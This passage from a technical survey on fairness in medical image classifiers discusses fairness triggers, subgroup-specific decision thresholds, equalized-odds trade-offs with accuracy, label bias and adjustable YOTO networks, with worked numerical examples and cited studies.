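A trigger applies the fairness term whenever the gap measured in training is at least τ. The gap may stay at or above τ if the term is too weak, and the trigger does not directly limit the gap among patients outside the training set. A Lagrangian multiplier that enforces a tolerance keeps growing while the gap is too large, whereas the weight of MultiFair's fairness loss stays the same however long the trigger has been on.

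In tests on FairVision with τ set to 0.02 for race, MultiFair reached an AUC of 89.0% for Asian, 86.0% for White and 83.2% for Black patients, a gap of 5.9 points, or nearly three times τ. For sex, where τ was 0.04, the gap was 3.7 points, just under τ, but the method did not enforce that limit.

The test set is probably also too small to show a gap as small as 0.02, since 244 of its 3,000 patients are Asian and 422 are Black. Lotfinia and colleagues tested simpler classifiers on the same collection and found that a race gap in AUC typically had to exceed 0.077 to count as significant, so MultiFair's 5.9 points could be largely due to chance. Averaging over six training runs, as Zubair and colleagues did, does not reduce this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test patients.

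The fairness part seems to have some effect. On FairVision, balancing image types alone left a gap of 6 to 7 points between men and women, compared with 3.7 for the full method. The fairness loss is the more likely cause of the smaller gap, since the batch factor stays so close to 1. With the fairness part alone, the sexes were nearly equal, but the AUC was only about 77% for each, compared with 88% for men and 84% for women under the full method.

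Zubair and colleagues also varied τ, with three runs per value. On FairVision, overall AUC and equity-scaled AUC rose until τ was about 0.04 and then declined. On a second collection, 10,000 eye images paired with clinical notes, both measures stayed about level from 0.01 to 0.08. Zubair and colleagues interpret the flat curve as robustness, but it would look the same if the trigger made little difference, for instance because noise kept it on at every setting. The peak on FairVision is also somewhat uncertain, because an earlier version of the paper reported that lower values of τ slightly improved performance on the same dataset.

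Neither sweep isolates the effect of the trigger, because τ also divides δ in the group factor. Varying τ while keeping δ/τ fixed would separate the two effects.

The penalty $\max(0, G-\tau)$ is zero until the gap $G$ passes τ and then grows with the excess, so it is smoother than MultiFair's fairness loss, which jumps from zero to its full value. The hinge that Kurian and colleagues use works the same way, with a trigger at zero on the margin between diseased and healthy images. Zubair and colleagues suggest hysteresis for future work, with one threshold for switching the fairness term on and a lower one for switching it off, so that small fluctuations do not flip it back and forth.

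### Equal ranking and the decision threshold

A trigger on the AUC gap does not control error rates, which also depend on the decision threshold. For example, in an earlier version of Zubair and colleagues' results, a ResNet (a standard image network) trained only on the eye images of the second collection had AUCs of 78.2% for Asian, 77.9% for Black and 77.3% for White patients. This gap of 0.9 points was smaller than any τ they used, but the equalized-odds gap was 18.7 points.

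MultiFair has the same problem. On FairVision, its equalized-odds gap for race is 14.5 points, while its AUC gap is 5.9 points. Zubair and colleagues computed the equalized-odds gap using a threshold of 0.5 for every patient. When they instead compared sensitivities at 90% specificity, the race gap was only 1.7 points. If they held specificity at 90% within each subgroup, which in effect gives each subgroup its own threshold, then most of the 14.5-point gap came from where the shared threshold fell in each subgroup's scores. They acknowledge that raising AUC need not narrow threshold-based gaps, and they propose a threshold-aware fairness term as a next step.

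A threshold of 0.5 is justified when scores are calibrated and a missed case is as harmful as a false alarm. The two errors are equally harmful for few diseases, and when a disease is rare, hardly any patients may score above 0.5. Most studies therefore choose the threshold on validation images and keep it for the test. Kurian and colleagues use the threshold that maximises Youden's J (TPR minus FPR), as do Shoby, Palmer and Kurian (2026) in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification*. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) uses a balanced threshold, where sensitivity and specificity are about equal.

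Maximising Youden's J implies a judgement about harm, because it is the same as maximising net benefit with the relative harm $w$ set to the odds of the disease. At a prevalence of 10%, one missed case counts as much as nine false alarms. At 50%, it counts as much as one. A clinician might agree with either weighting, but the prevalence in the dataset determines which one is used.

All of these rules leave the gap in place when one subgroup's scores are shifted. In the earlier example of 16 patients, where one subgroup's scores were 0.15 higher, Youden's J and the balanced rule both allow the fixed rule's shared threshold of 0.50, so the error rates stay just as unequal.

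On retinal maps for glaucoma, Shoby and colleagues found a race gap of 3.4 points in TPR and 15.7 points in FPR under ordinary training, with the threshold that maximised J. Their method, a penalty that stops the network from relying on a few dominant neurons and needs no information on race, cut the FPR gap to 10.7 points but lowered the AUC from 84.7% to 81.7%. On images of skin lesions, the method cut the age gap in TPR from 10.8 points to 0.9 but left the FPR gap at 12.3. Each model had its own threshold, so some of these changes may come from a shift in the threshold instead of fairer scores.

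### One threshold for each subgroup

Giving each subgroup its own threshold can compensate for shifted scores. In the example, thresholds of 0.50 for the lower-scoring subgroup and 0.65 for the higher-scoring one make their error rates identical without retraining.

Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024), in *FairREAD*, built this into a chest X-ray classifier. They first train an encoder to discard information about sex, age and race, then feed the three attributes back into later layers in a controlled way, so that the network can use them where they are medically relevant. Finally, they set a threshold for each of the eight subgroups formed by crossing two sexes, two age bands and two racial categories. For subgroup $g$ it is

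$$\theta_g=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\big|\text{TPR}_g(\theta)-\text{TNR}_g(\theta)\big|,$$

where TNR, the true-negative rate, is another name for specificity. Gao and colleagues call this the min-gap rule. The gap in the name lies between the two rates within one subgroup, not between subgroups. If two subgroups have the same AUC and similar curves, the rule gives them similar error rates. If the model ranks patients better in one of them, a difference remains.

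They compared it with three other rules on the same trained model and averaged the results over four findings in CheXpert. The G-mean rule maximises the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity.

| Rule | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.377 |
| Youden's J | 0.736 | 0.176 |
| G-mean | 0.737 | 0.155 |
| Min-gap | 0.736 | 0.129 |

The high accuracy at 0.5 is misleading because most images do not show the disease and the model classifies almost all images as healthy at that threshold. The other three have equal accuracy, and min-gap has the smallest gap among them. The comparison does not include a single shared threshold chosen by the min-gap rule, so it does not separate the benefit of the rule from the benefit of having one threshold per subgroup.

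The 16-patient example suggests why Youden's J does worse. In the lower-scoring subgroup, thresholds of 0.35 and 0.50 both give a J of 0.75, but 0.35 catches every case while 0.50 avoids every false alarm. The same tie occurs in the other subgroup at 0.50 and 0.65. Maximizing J separately in each subgroup could therefore still select 0.50 for both, which would restore the original gap. Min-gap breaks the tie, but it has a drawback in a sample this small.

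| Thresholds, lower- and higher-scoring subgroup | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 1.00 | 0 and 0.25 |
| 0.50 and 0.65 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.42 and 0.57 (min-gap) | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Min-gap produces parity with one false alarm in each subgroup and no extra case found, because it minimizes the difference between the subgroups' rates without considering whether the rates are good. With many patients, the TPR and FPR change smoothly with the threshold, and these wasted false alarms disappear.

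The strongest evidence for separate thresholds comes from the chest X-ray models of Lotfinia and colleagues, which had significant race gaps in FPR but not in AUC. On MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected if the two were unrelated. The same was true for sex in 102 of the 117 models, against an expected 59. This pattern would appear if one group's scores were shifted relative to another's. No change in pretraining removed the gap, and adjusting a threshold takes almost no effort, so they advise looking at each group's threshold before retraining a model. They did not test any threshold method, and the race gaps in sensitivity were not significant in either hospital.

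Thresholds cannot remove a difference between groups in how well a classifier ranks their cases. Gao and colleagues also applied min-gap thresholds to the classifier from ordinary training, and its equalized-odds gap was still 0.168, with an AUC gap of 0.096 between the eight subgroups. Thresholds also cannot close the age gaps in AUC that Lotfinia and colleagues found.

Exact equalized odds can require some diagnoses to be random. Each threshold fixes one pair of TPR and FPR for a subgroup, and two subgroups may have no pair in common. As *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) notes, the software can then mix thresholds at random. Suppose the model finds 90% of cases in subgroup A and 80% in subgroup B, both at an FPR of 10%. To bring A down to B's rates, the software could ignore the images of one in eight of A's patients, chosen at random,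 and call a random 10% of those patients diseased. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) formalises why A's rate has to fall: adjusting a finished model can reach only the error rates that its scores already allow in each subgroup, and B's TPR cannot rise to 90% without more false alarms. A doctor would probably struggle to defend this to A's patients. Requiring only equal TPRs avoids the randomisation, because some threshold in each subgroup gives approximately the required rate.

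Another objection comes from the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity. When prevalence differs between subgroups, thresholds that equalise the error rates can correspond to different levels of risk. The model might then classify a patient with a 70% risk as healthy in the subgroup where the disease is common, and a patient with a 55% risk as diseased in the subgroup where it is rare.

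Which side is right therefore depends on why the scores differ. If a score of 0.6 corresponds to a higher real risk in one subgroup than in another, a shared threshold leads to different decisions for patients at the same risk, and separate thresholds correct this. If the score corresponds to the same risk in both subgroups, separate thresholds cause that unequal treatment. Checking calibration in each subgroup can show which case applies, as long as the labels are right.

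Separate thresholds also require more data than small subgroups have. FairVision's validation set has 1,000 patients, so about 85 are Asian and about 41 of those have glaucoma. A threshold set to catch 80% of those 41 cases could easily catch anywhere from 68% to 92% of glaucoma cases among Asian patients in general. Gao and colleagues had only 31 Native American samples in their version of CheXpert, four of them in the test set, and merged all non-White patients into one category. They acknowledge that this can hide unfairness within the category. They also warn that fitting thresholds by subgroup can produce extreme values that work badly on new data. Their own thresholds come from the training images, where a network's scores are usually more extreme than on new patients.

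The thresholds may then fail at another hospital. When Gao and colleagues applied their CheXpert models and thresholds to MIMIC-CXR, the equalized-odds gap for an enlarged heart rose from 0.113 to 0.378. For fluid around the lungs it rose from 0.077 to 0.166, although the overall AUC was slightly higher at the new hospital (0.911 against 0.901).

A clinic would also have to know the attribute for every patient and be willing to let it change the diagnosis. Only two of the six chest X-ray collections in Lotfinia and colleagues' study include race. The study cites work by Lotter that instead set separate thresholds for the two standard X-ray views, one of which is typically used for patients too ill to stand. This reduced a racial gap in missed disease without using race. A threshold for each type of image is easier to justify than one for each type of patient when the gap comes from how the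 hospital took the image.

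## What equal error rates cost in accuracy

Where a network ranks one subgroup's patients better than another's, equal error rates usually cost accuracy even with separate thresholds, and the cost grows as the tolerance on the gap gets tighter. The trade-off curve describes this relation. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define it as the smallest gap that any model in a given class $\mathcal H$, such as all networks of one architecture, can reach at an accuracy of at least ψ:

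$$G^*(\psi)=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\,G(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{accuracy}(h)\ge\psi.$$

A model lies on the curve if it is undominated, meaning that no other model in the class has higher accuracy without a larger gap, or a smaller gap without lower accuracy.

Tightening the tolerance can only rule out models, so the best remaining model cannot be more accurate than the best one before. It may be equally accurate. If the most accurate model has a gap of 0.03, any tolerance of 0.03 or more leaves accuracy unchanged. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) derives a formula for the lowest possible loss at each allowed gap in a simplified setting. In its plots, this loss falls as the allowed gap grows and then stays level.

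### Two groups with fixed scores

Suppose groups A and B have equal numbers of patients, and half the patients in each group are diseased. The scores of healthy patients follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of diseased patients follow the same curve moved up by 2.0 in group A and by 1.5 in group B. The most accurate threshold for each group lies halfway between its two means, at 1.0 in A and 0.75 in B. These thresholds give an accuracy of 84.1% in A and 77.3% in B, or 80.7% overall.

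Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out which error rates equalized odds allows when a developer can change the decisions but not the scores. Each threshold gives a subgroup one pair of TPR and FPR, and these pairs form the subgroup's ROC curve. Random decisions add pairs below the curve but none above it. Equalized odds requires every subgroup to have the same pair, so the best TPR available at each FPR is that of the subgroup whose curve is lowest there.

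Here B's ROC curve lies below A's throughout, so the best pair of rates the two groups can share is B's own best, a TPR of 77.3% and an FPR of 22.7%. A's own best rates are 84.1% and 15.9%. To bring A to B's rates, the software can replace the diagnosis of one in five of A's patients, chosen at random, with a coin toss. This lowers overall accuracy by 3.4 points, entirely through worse diagnoses in A, with no improvement for B.

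| Requirement | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Overall | TPR gap, points | FPR gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 77.3% | 80.7% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Both gaps at most 5 points | 82.3% | 77.3% | 79.8% | 5 | 5 |
| Both gaps at most 2 points | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Equalized odds | 77.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Equal TPR only | 84.0% | 77.1% | 80.6% | 0 | 13.6 |

Each extra point of tolerance raises overall accuracy by half a point until the tolerance reaches 6.8 points, after which accuracy stays the same. Equal opportunity, in the last row, lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, because each group can move its threshold slightly and no coin tosses are needed. But it doubles the FPR gap, so 27 of every 100 healthy patients in B and 13 of every 100 in A would get a false alarm.

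The loss in accuracy also depends on the sizes of the groups. Exact equalized odds would lower overall accuracy by 6.1 points if A had 90% of the patients, but by 0.7 points if A had 10%. The loss is therefore largest when the worse-served group is small, which is common in medical datasets.

### When retraining can remove the loss

The accuracy loss in the example is unavoidable only because the scores are fixed. If an encoder separated positive from negative patients in group B as well as it does in group A, accuracy would be 84.1% in both groups. Equalized odds would then cause no loss, and overall accuracy would be 3.4 points higher than the original unconstrained classifier's.

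Sometimes no encoder can do this, because the images of one group carry less information about the disease. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score equals the true probability of disease given the image and the sensitive attribute, then no classifier satisfying equalized odds is more accurate than the best such classifier built from that score. They also bound the extra error from using an imperfect score. If, for every threshold, subgroup and true label, the share of patients who score above the threshold is within $d$ of the share under the ideal score, the extra error is at most $2\sqrt2\,d$. When $d$ is 0.01, this bound is 2.8 percentage points, so the guarantee is not very useful unless the score is very close to ideal.

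*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, 2017) showed that when scores are further from ideal, correcting the decisions after training can be far from optimal, and concluded that equal error rates have to be required during training. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) adds that a corrected classifier performs no better than the weakest group and often worse. It does worse when the groups' ROC curves cross, because the best pair of error rates the groups can share can then lie below the best point of each curve.

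Training with a fairness term may therefore avoid some of the loss in accuracy. Kurian and colleagues used a margin that cut the joint gap by more than a third and lowered AUC by 0.006, which suggests that the loss can be small.

More data is the other obvious remedy. The evidence for it is mixed, and neither of the two studies discussed here used images. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) used electronic health records to test training methods designed to help the patient subgroups with the worst results. These methods rarely did better than ordinary training. The study concludes that larger samples from those subgroups, or new measurements that make the prediction less noisy, may be necessary. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tried adding data for intensive-care patients, with race as the sensitive attribute.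 Neither increasing a subgroup's representation alone nor choosing the data source most similar to the target hospital reliably improved the subgroup's results. Combining careful data selection with recalibration worked best for most subgroups.

Which group to sample more depends on what the developer knows about the data. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analysed a single linear model that serves two groups, and measured the gap between them as the difference in squared error. If the developer knows how the measurements are distributed in each group, the best plan takes more samples from the group that has more weight in the objective and whose measurements vary more. Without this knowledge, roughly equal samples are better when the link between measurements and outcome differs strongly between the groups. They found similar mechanisms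 in logistic regression, but the results may not apply to deep networks, which learn their own features.

### When theory predicts a cost

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, studied which properties of the data determine how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy. Their results cover demographic parity and equal opportunity but not equalized odds. There is no loss of accuracy if the constraint requires no more parity than the most accurate classifier already has. Beyond that, the loss depends on how closely the probability of disease and the probability of belonging to a subgroup align across patients.

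One of their illustrations uses a single measurement spread evenly between −1 and 1. Patients above 0 have the disease, so a perfect classifier exists, and patients above a cut-off $t$ belong to subgroup 1. With $t$ at 0, subgroup 1 consists of exactly the diseased patients, and demographic parity lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. With $t$ at 0.5, subgroup 1 is a quarter of the patients, all diseased, and a third of the other patients are diseased. The best classifier with parity flags a third of each subgroup and is 83.3% accurate. Equal opportunity does not lower accuracy in either case, because the perfect classifier finds every diseased patient.

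Menon and Williamson also prove that when the gap is a difference between rates, the accuracy lost is a convex function of the gap, so each further reduction of the same size loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. Ramirez and colleagues object that no fixed penalty weight can reach some solutions, a problem that arises where the trade-off curve is not convex. Because the proof covers every possible classifier, including randomised ones, any such part of the curve would have to come from the limits of a particular network or its training.

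The most accurate classifier under either requirement compares each patient's true probability of disease with a threshold that is shifted for each subgroup. In the bell-curve example with equal TPRs, it classifies patients in A as diseased when their risk is above 56% and patients in B when it is above 45%. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this result to several sensitive attributes at once.

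Differences in prevalence cause another conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions: calibration within each subgroup, equal average scores for diseased patients across subgroups, and equal average scores for healthy patients. The soft equalized-odds term measures violations of the two conditions on averages. Let $k$ be the prevalence in a subgroup, $x$ the average score of its diseased patients and $y$ that of its healthy patients. In a calibrated subgroup, the average score of all patients equals $k$, so

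$$kx+(1-k)y=k,\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=\frac{k}{1-k}(1-x).$$

Two subgroups with different prevalence can share the same $x$ and $y$ only if $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, which means perfect prediction. If $x$ is 0.6 in both subgroups, the healthy patients' calibrated scores average 0.04 where 10% of patients are ill and 0.17 where 30% are. A penalty that pulls these two averages together has to worsen the calibration of at least one subgroup, which raises the task loss because cross-entropy is lower when scores are calibrated. The conflict is mild when prevalence is nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect, and it disappears when prevalence is equal.

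### When the labels are wrong

All these losses in accuracy are measured against the recorded diagnoses. If doctors have missed the disease more often in one group, a fairer classifier can look less accurate on the dataset while being more accurate in reality.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, 500 of them diseased. A's labels are correct, but doctors missed 300 of B's 500 cases, so the dataset lists those patients as healthy. The missed cases look the same on the images as the diagnosed ones. A classifier that can tell the groups apart matches the most labels if it calls everyone in B healthy, because it then contradicts only the labels of the 200 diagnosed patients. A classifier that was correct about every patient in B would contradict 300 labels.

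| Most accurate classifier by recorded labels | Accuracy by recorded labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 90% | 75% |
| Equal TPR | 85% | 100% |
| Equalized odds | 75.6% | 90.6% |

Equal opportunity works here because the 200 recorded cases in B are real, so a correct classifier has the same TPR in both groups. Equalized odds does worse because 300 of the 800 patients recorded as healthy in B are ill. A correct classifier therefore appears to have an FPR of 37.5% in B, and equalized odds requires the same rate in A, where it causes about 188 real false alarms.

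*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves more generally that, under a wide range of label errors and missing cases, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is also the best one on the true data. Equalized odds and demographic parity achieve this under narrower conditions. The labels must not be too noisy, and the group with correct labels must be large enough. In the example, group A needs more than a fifth as many patients as group B. With fewer, the best way to equalise the TPRs by the recorded labels is to classify everybody as healthy. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) examined a dataset that contains too few diseased patients from one group but labels them correctly. Equalized odds recovers the best classifier in this case because leaving out cases at random does not change the error rates of a correct classifier.

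A network trained on false labels does not always learn to reproduce them. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports tests on medical images in which 25% of one group's positive patients were relabelled as healthy. For each combination of dataset and attribute, ten networks were trained on the false labels and ten on the true ones. Where a network could not easily recognise the group from the image (an AUC below 0.9), accuracy on clean test labels did not fall significantly, because the network learned one rule for everybody, shaped mostly by the correctly labelled group. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy fell in the mislabelled group.

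The labels used to choose the decision threshold also affect the true positive rate (TPR). In the mammography experiments of *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, where the mislabelled group was the majority and easy to recognise, that group's TPR was 0.898 when the threshold was chosen with clean validation labels and 0.518 when it was chosen with biased ones.

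*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that for any biased dataset there are ideal, unbiased data on which the same classifier is both as fair and as accurate as possible, and argues that accuracy on biased data is the wrong measure. But real patients may not match those ideal data. A gap between groups may also reflect a real difference in how visible the disease is, and in that case the loss of accuracy is real too. Hardt and colleagues prove that scores, labels and group membership are not enough to distinguish two different causes of a gap. A hospital that suspects its labels are biased would need independent evidence, such as biopsies or a second reading by specialists, before it could discount a measured loss of accuracy.

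### Nine penalty weights on glaucoma images

*Loss-Conditioned Utility-Fairness Boundary Modeling for Medical Imaging* traces the trade-off curve directly for one medical task, glaucoma detection. The researchers trained networks on the 3,300 retinal maps that Kurian and colleagues also used, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Their loss was $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{EO}}$, where $L_{\text{EO}}$ is the soft equalized-odds term, and they used nine evenly spaced values of λ from 0 to 1. In the additive form, these correspond to penalty weights of 0, 0.14, 0.33, 0.6, 1, 1.7, 3, 7 and infinity, so the grid is much coarser at high weights than the even spacing of λ suggests.

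They did this for four architectures: ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B1, DenseNet-121 and ViT-Small. In all, they trained 36 separate networks, each for 20 passes through the training data. The decision threshold stayed at 0.5, so differences between the networks come from training, not from retuning the threshold. They measured each network's accuracy and the difference form of its equalized-odds gap on the test images.

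Of the nine networks trained for each architecture, four were undominated for ResNet-18, five each for EfficientNet-B1 and DenseNet-121, and three for ViT-Small. All nine would have been undominated if every increase in λ had reduced both the gap and the accuracy. The most accurate network and the one with the smallest gap are always undominated, so ViT-Small had only one useful compromise between them. Nine points with unrelated accuracies and gaps would have 2.8 undominated ones on average, which is about as many as ViT-Small had and fewer than the other three architectures had. But a single training run per weight gives only a rough picture of the curve, and chance differences in a gap of a few points can easily reorder neighbouring networks.

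As the weight on fairness approached 1, accuracy fell from a little over 70% to around 50%, about the same as a coin toss, though DenseNet-121's fell somewhat less far. At a weight of 1, the loss contains only the fairness term, so it does not measure whether diagnoses are correct. A network that gives every patient a score of 0.5 then achieves the lowest possible loss, because the average score is 0.5 for diseased and healthy patients in both sexes. It also satisfies equalized odds exactly, like the model that calls every image healthy, because any threshold classifies all patients the same way.

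A perfect classifier would also bring the fairness term to zero, but gradient descent can shrink the term much more easily by squeezing all scores together. That works immediately, whereas separating diseased from healthy patients requires the network to learn something about the disease. A weight near 1 therefore pushes training towards a useless classifier that gives every patient nearly the same score.

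### One network for every weight

The nine-point sweep took nine training runs per architecture. The single network that takes the loss weights as an input needs only one. The method comes from You Only Train Once (YOTO), which Taufiq and colleagues had already adapted to fairness. For each batch, the software picks one of the nine pairs of weights at random, uses it in the loss and passes it to the network. After training, a user can set the weights to any value and get a different classifier without retraining.

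The weights enter through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). A small auxiliary network turns the pair of weights $w$ into a scale $\gamma(w)$ and a shift $\beta(w)$ for each channel of an intermediate layer, and the layer's output $T$ becomes

$$\gamma(w)\,T+\beta(w).$$

At the start of training, γ is 1 and β is 0, so the pretrained network behaves as usual at first and gradually learns to respond to the weights.

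The control on DenseNet-121 replaced the fairness term with a second copy of cross-entropy, and it ruled out the extra input, λ, as the cause of the smaller gaps. The network still received λ, but its loss, $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{task}}$, equalled $L_{\text{task}}$ for every λ. The training losses scattered in this control, whereas with the fairness term they followed an orderly path towards fairness.

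The table compares the single networks with the separately trained ones. Hypervolume is the area of the accuracy–gap plane that a set of models covers, measured from the worst corner, so larger is better.

| Architecture | Undominated, 9 separate networks | Undominated, one network at 9 weights | Undominated, one network at 121 weights | Hypervolume, separate | Hypervolume, one network at 121 weights |
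|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ViT-Small | 3 | 4 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The single network covers nearly the same area as separate networks trained for each penalty weight, with a ninth of the training runs. The hypervolume stays almost constant when the single network is evaluated at 121 penalty weights instead of nine, so the extra weights fill in the trade-off curve but hardly extend it.

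The researchers highlight one setting of the single ViT-Small network, with a sensitivity of 83.3% for one sex and 82.7% for the other, and a specificity of 66.7% for both. Balanced accuracy at this setting is about 75%, so the gap between the sexes was very small while accuracy stayed well above chance. The researchers seem to have picked this setting from the test results, which favours settings where the gap was small by luck.

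Such networks have done less well outside medicine. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, compared YOTO with four other methods on two collections of face photographs, census data and the COMPAS criminal records, using demographic parity as the fairness measure. YOTO had the lowest (worst) hypervolume on all four datasets. On the CelebA celebrity photographs it scored 0.61, against 0.73 for adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary classifier and 0.82 for Sakata and Fukuchi's own method. That method trains the features so that people whose decisions would change lie close to the fairest threshold, which means later threshold changes lose less accuracy. On a second measure, which penalises poor settings along the curve, YOTO did better on the two photograph collections than both methods that need retraining for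 each weight.

Limited network capacity may explain part of the deficit. Sakata and Fukuchi cite the original YOTO experiments, in which a single network typically had to be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones. The glaucoma networks kept their normal size, apart from small FiLM layers, and still nearly matched separately trained networks, but that result comes from only 3,300 images and one attribute.

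*You Only Debias Once* (2025) describes another way to make a classifier adjustable. The method trains a line of networks in parameter space, from the most accurate to the fairest, and the user picks one.

### Confidence bands for the curve

A measured trade-off curve depends on which patients are in the test set. Taufiq and colleagues show this by testing one model on two samples of COMPAS records. The two curves differ enough that a reader could mistake them for the results of a good and a bad training method. Their paper puts a band around the curve that contains the true curve with a stated probability, such as 95%.

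They start from a YOTO network and a calibration set, data that played no part in training. For a chosen λ, they compute the network's accuracy on this set and a margin of error. The simplest margin, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\alpha}},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration examples and α the allowed chance of error. With 1,000 patients and an α of 0.05, it is 4.3 points. The same formula applied to a TPR estimated from 41 diseased patients, the number of Asian glaucoma cases in FairVision's validation set, gives 21 points.

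The upper edge of the band is easy to set. If the network's accuracy is at least 70% and its gap at most 0.08, allowing for the margins, then the smallest possible gap at 70% accuracy cannot be above 0.08, however badly the network was trained, because the network itself achieves that gap. The lower edge is harder to set because a better model that nobody has trained might have a smaller gap. The lower edge therefore depends on the unknown distance between the network's gap and the best possible one. Taufiq and colleagues estimate this distance by training two more networks with ordinary fixed weights and lowering the edge until neither falls below it. They had to lower it for two of twelve curves. They also prove that the distance shrinks as the training set grows, under standard assumptions.

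A model above the band has a needlessly large gap for its accuracy, a model inside it may be as good as possible, and a model below it has a gap that is probably too small to be real. Across census, COMPAS, photograph and text data, 45% of the results from adversarial training lay above the band, as did 35% of those from a method that adjusts finished models and only 2% of those from separately trained networks with the same loss as YOTO. None of YOTO's own results lay above the band, but this is weak evidence because the band is built from them. Almost no rival fell below the band, which is stronger evidence for YOTO. Training YOTO took about 105 minutes, while a rival method needed 40 networks that each took roughly 100 minutes.

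The curves also differed considerably between datasets. Near-perfect parity was much easier to reach on the text data than on COMPAS, and on CelebA the gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%. Taufiq and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to use the same tolerance for all datasets. In medicine, the width of the band may be the bigger obstacle. The method needs a separate calibration set, and if a subgroup has only a few dozen diseased patients, the band could be too wide to rule out any plausible model.

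In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate the best possible curve without training a classifier. They use soft labels, which give the probability that each example is positive. If four patients have soft labels of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, even an ideal classifier is wrong about them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, an average error of 22.5%. To add a fairness requirement, Sharma and colleagues shift the threshold for each subgroup until the gap is small enough, then recompute the average error from the same soft labels.

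On synthetic data, everyday photographs and census records, the method's curve had less error than those of the fairness methods it was compared with, except for one that computes a looser lower bound by design. In principle, several radiologists could read each image to supply soft labels, so that an image in which seven of ten see a tumour is labelled 0.7. But these labels measure disagreement among readers, and an image with a tumour that all ten overlook would be labelled 0. The method covers only demographic parity and equal opportunity, so it cannot yet show how much of a loss under equalized odds is unavoidable.

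## Who gains and who loses when a gap is closed

A fall in overall accuracy does not show which patients bear it. Suppose subgroups A and B each have 100 diseased patients, and a classifier finds 90 of A's cases and 80 of B's. A fairness penalty could cut the TPR gap from 10 points to 3 in any of these ways:

| | Cases found, A | Cases found, B | TPR gap, points | Missed cases, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
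| Before | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| B improves | 90 | 87 | 3 | 23 |
| A gets worse | 83 | 80 | 3 | 37 |
| Both get worse | 76 | 73 | 3 | 51 |

The final gap is 3 points each time, but the number of missed cases ranges from 23 to 51. Reporting the overall TPR as well helps only partly, because different subgroup changes can produce the same overall change. If the overall TPR falls by 3.5 points, A may have lost 7 points while B stayed the same, both may have lost 3.5, or A may have lost 10 while B gained 3.

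The last two rows are examples of levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object to it where the loss does nothing for the worse-served subgroup (*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, 2023). When B can gain only if A loses, the change helps some patients and harms others, and its fairness depends on how much each side gains or loses. The usual penalties do not distinguish these cases, because lowering a correct score in A can reduce the fairness term as much as raising a score in B.

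### What fairness methods did to each subgroup

Fairness methods can lower accuracy for both groups, although researchers long assumed that they traded some accuracy in the better-served group for a gain in the other. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested published methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties in the loss, on the CelebA photographs, with sex as the sensitive attribute and results averaged over 13 labels. All the methods lowered accuracy for both men and women compared with the same network trained without them. All but one also lowered the TPR, the measure whose gap they were meant to close.

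To explain this, they split the gap in error between two subgroups into three parts:

$$\big|(N_A+U_A+V_A)-(N_B+U_B+V_B)\big|.$$

$N$ is the error from noisy labels, $U$ the error from a model too simple to fit the data (bias), and $V$ the extra error on new data (variance). For a large network trained on images with one label each, $N$ and $U$ are close to zero. The gap is then roughly $|V_A-V_B|$, which a penalty computed on the training images can barely affect. Yet the published methods did reduce the TPR gap on new images. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that these methods worked by damaging the network, for example through noisy gradients or unsuitable synthetic images, since a useless classifier has no gap.

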